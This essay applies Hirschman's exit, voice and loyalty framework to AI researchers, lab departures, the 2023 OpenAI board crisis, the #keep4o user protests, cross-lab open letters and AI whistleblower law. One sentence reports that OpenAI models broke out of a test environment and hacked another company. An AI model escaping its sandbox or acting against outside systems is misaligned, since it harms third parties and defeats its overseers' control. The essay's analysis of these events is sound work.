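# Exit, voice and loyalty in AI labs and AI-rich states: where Hirschman's framework breaks down

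## What Hirschman argued and who has applied it to AI

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced these three terms to describe how people react when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer stops buying, a member resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaint, petition, refusal or protest. Hirschman writes that people using voice "express their dissatisfaction directly to management or to some other authority" (quoted in Frey and Schneider, 2020, *Effective Voice*). Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and can make a member more willing to speak up.

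Arguments about AI companies often concern researchers who move between rival labs, the few who resign in public, and staff who sign open letters. Some writers also ask what leverage citizens would keep over a state that drew its revenue from AI instead of their work. Most people who make these arguments never mention Hirschman, but they rely on the mechanisms he described, which work only under certain conditions.

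### The Nigerian railway

Hirschman's argument grew out of a trip on Nigeria's state railway in the mid-1960s, according to a *Book review* (2013) of the biography *Worldly Philosopher*. He wondered why the service was so poor when it had to compete with trucks. The trucks even carried peanuts, a bulky crop grown some 800 miles from the ports. Most economists would have expected the competition to force the railway to improve.

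It had the opposite effect. The shippers who suffered most from late and unreliable trains hired trucks, and they were also the ones who would have made trouble had they been stuck with the railway. *Exit, voice, or loyalty… what should we do when things go wrong?* explains that the Nigerian state propped the railway up, so losing customers did not threaten it. Angry customers lobbying the government would have, but those customers had switched to trucks. Hirschman concluded that a monopoly might have served Nigeria better, because captive shippers would have had to fight for a decent railway.

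### The assumptions behind the framework

Hirschman thought of decline as a lapse that managers would correct if they noticed it and felt pressure to act. Exit does both, because when customers leave, managers see sales fall and have a reason to find the cause and fix it. This works only if the firm needs the money and the customers don't all leave at once. Hirschman thought it best for a firm to have a mixture of alert customers, whose leaving gives the warning, and inert ones, whose continued purchases pay for the repair.

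He also assumed that the people who care most about quality leave first. In a declining public school, these are the parents who follow what happens in the classroom, can afford a private school, and could have told the head teacher exactly what was wrong. *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa's 2022 essay on Hirschman's legacy in political science, adds that officials may even welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman later called the relation between exit and voice "hydraulic" because pressure that escapes through exit is no longer there to drive voice.

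Loyalty is Hirschman's answer to this problem. It "holds exit at bay and activates voice", a phrase Frey and Schneider quote from his book. A loyal member who has somewhere better to go stays for a while and argues, usually because she believes that she or someone else can turn things round. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Schoppa cites, criticised loyalty as an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that Hirschman had treated two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, as one. A person can speak up and still leave, or stay and say nothing.

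The last assumption is Hirschman's claim that the chances of voice are "appreciably strengthened if voice is backed up by the threat of exit", a passage that Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* quotes at length. The threat need not be carried out or even spoken, as long as both sides know it exists. OpenAI's staff made such a threat openly and collectively in 2023. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the railway example, because exit has to be easy enough to be believable but not so easy that people simply leave. Exit and voice can also rise together, as they did in East Germany in 1989. Once Hungary opened its border with Austria and East Germans had a way out, crowds who had been quiet for decades protested in the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin.

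### When leaving does not get you out

Hirschman made an exception for organisations whose output reaches people whether or not they belong. Economists call such output a public good when people want it, as with national defence, and Hirschman added the term "public evil" for output they do not want. Someone who stops buying a brand of toothpaste is no longer affected by its quality. But parents who take a child out of a bad public school still live in a town that the school helps to educate, and an official who resigns over a war is still a citizen of the country fighting it.

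In this case, leaving does not end the harm, so a member who has any influence inside has a reason to stay that does not depend on affection for the organisation. If she does leave, she has a reason to keep arguing from outside, because she still has to live with the result. Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, also saw how this reasoning can trap people. The worse the organisation becomes, the more an insider can persuade himself that he must stay to prevent something worse, and he may never resign. The exception matters a good deal for AI because a researcher who believes that her employer is building something dangerous to everyone does not escape the danger by changing jobs.

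### A formal version

The 1970 book left readers to judge how strong these effects are. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned the framework into a game between one citizen and a government. The government has just taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax. She can exit, complain, or put up with it. If she complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between exiting and staying. Exit here covers any withdrawal of support, such as moving her savings abroad or voting for another party.

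The outcome depends on three quantities. E is what exit is worth to the citizen, c is what she loses by using voice, and L is what the government gains from keeping her. Both c and L are positive.

| What happens | Citizen receives | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| She exits at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and keeps quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
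| She complains, the government ignores her, she exits | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The game is solved backwards from the last move, when a citizen whose complaint has failed chooses between leaving, which brings her E − c, and staying, which brings her −c. She leaves only if E is above 0. The government can work this out in advance. If it knows she will stay, ignoring her brings it 1 + L and giving way brings only L, so it ignores her. If it knows she will leave, ignoring her brings 1 and giving way brings L, so it gives way only if L is above 1. Voice therefore succeeds only when E is above 0, which makes her threat to leave credible, and L is above 1, which makes the government dependent on her. Even then, she will complain only if E is no greater than 1 − c, because otherwise she would do better by leaving straight away.

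Suppose E = 0.4, c = 0.1 and L = 1.5. If the government ignored her complaint, the citizen would get 0.3 by leaving and −0.1 by staying, so she would leave. The government would then get 1, but it would get 1.5 by giving way, so it gives way. At her first move, the citizen therefore expects 0.9 from complaining, 0.4 from leaving and 0 from staying silent. She complains and gets her benefit back.

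If E rises to 0.95 and the other values stay the same, the government would still give way if the citizen complained, but the citizen leaves without complaining because 0.95 is more than the 0.9 that complaining would bring. This explains one part of the Nigerian railway example, in which the customers best placed to leave did not bother to complain. The other part is a low L, since the railway did not need their money.

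Clark, Golder and Golder think Hirschman had the logic backwards when he wrote that people decide whether to leave based on how well voice might work. In their game, voice works because of what the citizen can do if it fails. They also use "loyalty" to mean simply staying and putting up with the loss, which people in their game do when they have no power. Everywhere else in this report, "loyalty" means an attachment, as it does in Hirschman.

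In an extended version, the government first decides whether to take the benefit, and its payoff falls if the citizen complains. With the numbers above, if the government took the benefit, the citizen would complain and the government would give it back, ending up with less than 1.5. It gets the full 1.5 by leaving her alone, so it does. People with leverage may therefore never need to complain, which makes their leverage hard to observe. If a company's staff are silent, they could be powerless, or management could already be taking care not to provoke them.

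Schoppa objects that the model leaves out the hardest part of politics, which is getting people to act together. Clark and his co-authors assume that a group has already solved this problem or never had it. Schoppa argues that people find it easier to act together when they cannot leave, because they share the same trouble and none of them can escape it alone. A sudden shock can then move a whole population to protest. Their complaints also contain information about what has gone wrong and what would fix it. He argues that leaders respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but respond less in between. The two sides disagree about whether a credible threat to leave is necessary for voice or only one source of its strength, and the evidence from AI bears on this question.

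### Who has used Hirschman's terms for AI

Few writers have explicitly applied Hirschman to AI. Cato Unbound's essay is about technology in general and mentions AI in passing, and Frey and Schneider write about online communities. The explicit applications to AI companies are a 2020 analysis of activism among AI researchers and two 2026 studies of protesting ChatGPT users, one of which uses Hirschman only in its literature review.

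The earliest application to AI is Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He drew on Hirschman through the labour economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff, who had used the idea of voice in 1984 to explain what trade unions do besides raising wages. Belfield wanted to know why AI researchers and other technology workers had won several arguments with their employers, though hardly any of them belonged to a union. His best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract held by Google. The contract became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and Google announced in June that it would not renew it.

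His explanation was scarce talent. Newcomers to the field could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, their employers could not easily replace them, and they could find similar work elsewhere. In the terms of the formal model, which came from a separate literature, scarcity raised both E and L. Belfield opened the paper with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers could do the most good if they "vote with their feet". This was an argument about exit, though Hassabis did not name Hirschman as Belfield did. Belfield also cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left an employer over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

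Belfield also saw weaknesses in the workers' position. Non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after they had left. More people were training for the field, and he could not tell whether demand would keep up or whether a larger workforce would stay as united as the small one had been. The paper predates ChatGPT, and it interprets its cases rather than testing the theory. Scarce talent cannot have been enough by itself, because talent was just as scarce in 2018, when staff at several companies protested against work for US immigration agencies, and Belfield did not count those protests as clear successes.

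The two later studies concern customers. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them had built their work around the older model or treated it as a companion, and they protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, dating from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Using word lists, Lai found that 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing the choice of model also made claims about rights or consent, against 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with openly coercive words such as "forced",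 though there were only 31 of these. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern.

Lai uses Hirschman to explain why so few posts mentioned moving to another company's model. ChatGPT was central to these users' work and study, and many thought their companion was inseparable from GPT-4o, so no rival could supply it. In Lai's reading, exit was closed to them, which left only voice. This reading is plausible, but Lai did not measure how hard it would have been for anyone to leave.

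In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the same hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and gathered 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and 57,419 were clear enough to classify. Of these, 48% contained a definite demand, most often that OpenAI explain itself and answer for its decisions, or that it keep GPT-4o available. Only 2.32% were mainly about alternatives. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, users wrote that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Wu mentions Hirschman in the literature review, next to work on switching costs, but does not test his idea. The figures are provisional because Wu had checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, but not yet the coding of themes or demands.

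Both studies found a great deal of voice where exit looked difficult, as Hirschman would have expected. But both drew their posts from a protest hashtag, #keep4o, and users who had cancelled their subscriptions and moved to a rival had little reason to keep posting under it. This may partly explain why few posts discussed alternatives.

The August reversal is harder to explain with the formal model, in which a company ignores customers who cannot leave. Schoppa's argument would explain it, since these users shared a sudden loss and organised around it. So would a variant of the model in which the government does not know who can leave. In that variant, people who cannot leave can complain alongside those who can, and they gain if the government thinks the threat to leave is likely enough to be real. OpenAI may likewise have been unable to tell which angry users would cancel. In February 2026,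 however, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice. Posting reached its highest level in the period Wu studied, but the retirement went ahead. Neither study counts cancelled subscriptions or estimates what OpenAI stood to lose on either occasion, so they cannot show whether the company had come to depend less on these users or had learned that most of them would stay.

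## When researchers leave one AI lab for a rival

### The 2023 revolt at OpenAI

Hirschman's claim that a threat to leave strengthens voice closely fits what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday, and Greg Brockman, the president, quit in solidarity. By the following Monday afternoon, more than 95% of the company's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless both men returned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The board gave way, and Altman was back within days.

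The threat was credible because the signatories had somewhere to go. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, had announced a new research division for Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, adds that the head of Salesforce offered to match the pay of anyone who left. In the formal model, these offers raised E, the value of exit, well above zero. L, the company's dependence on its staff, was already high, because OpenAI could not have built or run its models without them. Most employees still preferred getting the old OpenAI back to starting again at Microsoft, so they tried complaining first. Microsoft's offer also covered everyone, so nobody had to resign alone and hope that colleagues would follow. This eased the collective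 action problem that Schoppa thinks the model ignores.

But some of this leverage belonged to Microsoft. In Hirschman's examples the alternative already exists, as trucks did in Nigeria. Here Microsoft, an investor with a large stake in the outcome, created the alternative over a weekend, and according to Hetzner, Nadella did so to force the board to act. The near-unanimous signatures are also weaker evidence of what each employee wanted than they seem, because once most employees had signed the letter, anyone who hadn't risked standing out to a chief executive who was probably coming back.

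The outcome of the revolt is harder to fit into Hirschman's framework. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit in charge of the company so that its directors could place safe development ahead of profit, and the directors could halt work on artificial general intelligence. After the revolt, three of them lost their seats, including the independent directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The replacements, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, had a reputation for being friendlier to investors. Hirschman treated voice as a way of bringing a failing organisation back to its purpose. OpenAI's staff and board disagreed about whether the board was wrecking the company or doing its job, and the framework offers no way to decide who was right.

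The employees overrode the board that was meant to restrain the company, so this kind of leverage can remove a restraint as well as impose one. But it would be too strong to say that they overruled a safety decision. The board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, denied that the board had dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

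### The same people at different labs

Nadella's offer to hire OpenAI's researchers worked as a threat because they could have carried on with much the same work at Microsoft. For the same reason, leaving for a rival doesn't help someone who is worried about the work itself, since the work can continue there.

Hirschman described a similar problem among competing firms whose products all have the same fault. Each firm loses unhappy customers to its rivals and gains theirs. Sales hold steady, so no manager feels pressure to fix the fault, and customers keep switching in search of a better product that nobody makes. Hirschman thought a monopoly might serve such customers better, as it might have served Nigeria's shippers.

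Researchers at frontier labs move between rival companies, and some return to one they left. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, later founded Thinking Machines Lab, and in January 2026 three members of its founding team went back to OpenAI. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left later that year, reportedly also to return to OpenAI and work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* groups her move with those of Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who left Google for Anthropic. The companies also invest in one another and buy one another's services.

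Labs notice when prominent researchers leave, so the comparison with anonymous customers is imperfect, but it is less clear what labs learn from these departures. According to Axios, researchers move for money, computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical ideas. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), a former OpenAI researcher says the January departures had more to do with money than anything else. Thinking Machines felt the loss of its founders, but a lab in that position has reason to raise pay and buy more chips, and little reason to become more careful. Hirschman assumed that managers would learn from exit that quality had declined, whereas managers at these labs mostly learn that someone else made a better offer.

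When researchers change employers, the total amount of work on more capable AI may change little. Suppose that labs A and B each employ 50 researchers on capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful, and that each researcher does one unit of work a year. Then ten researchers leave A.

| What the ten do | Lab A | Lab B | New lab C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where they are | 50 | 50 | – | 100 |
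| Join B | 40 | 60 | – | 100 |
| Found C, which hires 20 people from outside the field | 40 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| Found C as above, while A refills its ten posts from outside | 50 | 50 | 30 | 130 |
| Found C with no new hires, and six of the ten switch to safety research | 40 | 50 | 4 | 94 |

If ten of lab A's 50 researchers join lab B, A loses a fifth of its researchers, but the total across the labs remains 100. If the ten found lab C instead, the total depends on whether they attract money and people that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first large funding round, enough to hire many newcomers and rent many chips. The total falls only if more people give up capabilities work than the labs bring in from outside.

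The example leaves out several effects. Researchers are not interchangeable, so A might struggle to replace its best ten. Moves also interrupt projects, which can slow everyone down for a time. But people who leave take what they know with them, so their new lab can soon also use methods the old one discovered. Determining which of these effects are largest would require data on hiring and spending at each lab.

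### Whether a new rival speeds up the race

Anthropic is the main test of these possibilities, and people who worry about AI disagree sharply about it. Its critics argue that the founders accelerated AI development twice. At OpenAI, several of them helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published research showing that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. The founders then started a competitor that raised billions of dollars and began selling increasingly capable models.

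Critics can point to ChatGPT's release as evidence. Platformer cites reporting by *The Atlantic* that OpenAI launched the chatbot in 2022 more because it feared Anthropic was about to launch one than because it was sure of the benefits. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model that spring but held it back. If the report is right, Anthropic sped up OpenAI's launch despite its own caution, because OpenAI had a rival whose plans it did not know.

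Anthropic's defenders reply that a lab with higher standards can push the others to raise theirs, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* in early 2025 argues similarly that breakaway companies in general put pressure on the firms their founders left by proving that a different approach can work. Exit would then be working as Hirschman hoped, with a better competitor forcing a worse one to improve.

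Some evidence supports this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that made further scaling conditional on safety measures, and OpenAI later adopted one too. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's policy includes a pledge to pause development if a model reaches the highest tier of risk. But OpenAI might have written such a policy anyway, and a pledge only works if the company is willing to apply it. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, several outside experts told *Fortune* that the incident may have reached that tier. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had.

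Both sides could be right, since a new competitor could bring products forward and also improve safety practices. They disagree about what would have happened without Anthropic. If Google or another company would soon have built similar models, the founders did little to speed up development, and the example they set may have been worth it. They sped it up considerably if OpenAI would otherwise have led unchallenged for years. It also matters whether they could have changed OpenAI by staying, and the events of 2023 suggest that even its board found that difficult. For now, the evidence of acceleration is more specific, because it concerns a particular decision and the reason for it, while the evidence of higher standards is mostly that one company's policy came before another's.

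### Whether labs will keep needing their researchers

Even if moving to a rival changes little, the ability to move might still give staff influence at their current lab. The Brookings essay argues that this influence is enormous. Its author cites an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and the best were receiving $5 million or more a year. Losing such people could destroy a lab, so the author calls them society's first and last line of defence and expects their power to grow. Belfield made the same scarcity argument in 2020, when salaries were much lower. The essay concedes that executives still control the budgets and that others replace researchers who resign because they cannot change a company's direction.

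Since then, AI has taken over part of the researchers' work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated rate of 35%, up from 13%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

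In the formal model, this would lower L. A company whose agents can keep its experiments running has less to fear from a walkout, and a letter like the one in 2023 would frighten its board less. Axios reports that some researchers expect their skills to command a premium for only a limited time, and worry that automation will then weaken their bargaining power. This gives them a reason to use their leverage soon, whether to change how their lab behaves or to get the best possible pay.

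But the agents' success rate does not measure how much OpenAI depends on its researchers. The agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. Automation could even make losing some of these people more damaging. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's claim that agents do three days' work for every day a human researcher does. If only one person knows how to direct a group of agents, the company could lose their work as well as hers when she resigns, though it would lose much less if any colleague could take over. Leverage will probably shrink for most staff and become concentrated in a few senior people, who often have the largest financial stake in the company and the closest ties to management.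 The competition for well-known researchers in 2026 is consistent with this but does not prove it.

### A demand made across rival labs

Staff who think every lab shares the same fault could try joint voice, a demand that employees of competing companies make together. It avoids the problem of exchanged customers because nobody has to leave. Employees can also use it to ask for something that no company would do alone.

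Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains the difficulty with a standard example from game theory. Suppose that two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both get 1 when they would each have got 3 by slowing down together. If employees persuade only one lab to slow down, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Hirschman assumed that managers could correct a lapse once they noticed it and felt enough pressure. Here, managers may notice the lapse and even agree with the complaint, but still be unwilling to act alone.

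On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown now, but they asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of such research. The list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* that day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

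Many people signed the open letter, but they were a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
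| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The employee figures are rough and include many people who do no research. Still, a far smaller share signed in 2026 than the 95% who signed at OpenAI in 2023. The 2023 signatories threatened to leave, and their own jobs and shares were at stake. The 2026 signatories made no threats, and the US government, unlike OpenAI's board, would lose no staff by ignoring them.

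Many of the signatories were the people who would normally receive a complaint. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The statement still counts as voice, because Hirschman's definition includes appeals to an authority other than management, but it is no longer a case of staff pressing their employer to change.

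The staff may have already won the argument inside their companies. Or the companies may have been lobbying for rules they wanted anyway, with their employees' names adding weight to the request. A third possibility, consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, is that managers and staff both wanted to slow down and needed someone outside to make their rivals slow down too. The public record doesn't show which of these is closest to the truth, and the answer probably differs between signatories. Management's support clearly made signing safer, at least for those who agreed with the wording. It also made a signature less informative, because an employee takes much less risk by signing something her chief executive has signed than by contradicting him.

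The wording also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought that phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" played down the danger. thezvi agreed that the text was deliberately ambiguous but defended the ambiguity as necessary to get so many people, and so many senior ones, to sign. Joint voice often involves this trade-off, because a demand that suits employees, executives and several rival companies tends to require little of each.

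The statement may still have worked in the way that Schoppa emphasises, by giving officials information. Legislators cannot easily tell from outside how close the labs are to automating research, so they can learn something when over a thousand insiders and their bosses say they are worried. US congressman Josh Gottheimer publicly backed the statement a week later, though his support falls far short of the international system that the signatories asked for.

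### Anthropic's delay

Four months after the statement, one lab did slow part of its work without waiting for the others. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but the order of events does not show that the statement caused the delay. Staff pressure could also have played a part without leaving any public trace, as the extended version of the formal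 model allows.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to matter much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland reports the group's median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group expected more from another of Amodei's measures, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. In the group's model, keeping that rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

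Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If they had left to do the same jobs at OpenAI, total capabilities work would have stayed about the same. Reassigning them reduces it, unless Anthropic fills their old posts with new hires or AI agents. Employees could press for more reassignments at their own labs without waiting for a government to act, although a lab that went much further than its rivals would face the prisoner's dilemma again.

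## Resigning in public from a secretive company with a mission

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Most researchers who leave a frontier lab say little in public about why. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026, he published a long post on X accusing the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked other researchers to consider whether to put their heads down or "call for different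 conditions".

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. Sceptics often suspect that warnings from AI companies are meant to make their products seem powerful, and Coxon could answer that he no longer gained anything from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which might benefit from bad news about a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly in his post.

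Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. His resignation was therefore a warning about where the company was heading, not an accusation of any particular misconduct.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mainly to timing. By September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and politicians of both parties had begun to restrict construction. He also suggests that people may have taken the warning more seriously because they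 kept seeing it. Repetition can have this effect whether a claim is true or false, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right. The next person who resigns also cannot count on a similar audience.

Politicians responded quickly. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Independent senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Sanders had called for AI regulation before, so the post probably did not change his mind, but it gave him an occasion to press for it.

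### What outsiders can learn from a departure

A researcher who resigns in public is trying to inform outsiders as well as the company's managers. Legislators, journalists and future recruits cannot inspect an unreleased model or read a lab's internal arguments about safety. They also cannot easily tell a resignation in protest from a move to a better job unless the researcher explains the decision.

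Outsiders can learn much more from a resignation if they know the reason for it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious hidden safety problem. If it has one, 15 of every 100 researchers leave in a year, ten for better offers and five in protest. If it has none, 11 leave, ten for better offers and one in protest over a mistaken fear. When a researcher leaves and a contract keeps her from saying why, outsiders should raise their estimate only to about 25%. If they learn that she left in protest, they should raise it to (0.2 × 5) ÷ (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1), or about 56%.

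Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose equity that had already vested, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The terms would have stopped them criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press reported the practice in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

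Hirschman did not consider an organisation that could penalise people financially for speaking after they left. In the formal model, the cost c applies only to complaints made before leaving. OpenAI's terms added a second, much larger cost for complaining afterwards, but none for leaving quietly. The terms would have silenced the people with the most valuable shares, who had often been there longest and knew most.

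In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

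### The law since 2024

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law in the US with whistleblower protection written for AI. It covers warnings even when nobody has broken a law, but only about catastrophic dangers, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this threshold is too high. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out a researcher who works on training, as Coxon did.

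The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, a standard that already applies to federal employees. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. Congress had not passed it by late August 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

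Even this bill would not have covered a resignation like Coxon's. Bullock and Arnold point out that it protects reports made inside the company or to government officials, but not disclosures to the media. It probably wouldn't cover fears about highly speculative future harms either. A broader law could let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor, which is a good reason for the limit. But the limit means the bill would do most for people who stay and report a particular danger. Someone who wants to tell the public that the whole race is a mistake would still depend on a former employer's goodwill or fear of bad publicity.

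According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was about to publish its own in late 2025. OpenAI's policy gives few specific guarantees and sends complaints through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company against them. Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing theirs.

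Outsiders can find a dismissal as hard to interpret as a resignation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers who watch it happen will draw their own conclusions about whether speaking up is safe.

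### When one exit prompts others to speak

Outsiders learned more from Coxon's resignation than the calculation above allows for, because people still at Anthropic replied to it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In his view, researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

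A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, had already found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. But the replies came from named people who run the relevant research, and were about their own employer. Anyone who had dismissed Coxon as a new recruit with a grievance now had to explain why his senior colleagues agreed with him. They are not fully independent witnesses, since people who work together on a problem share much of their evidence and many of their assumptions.

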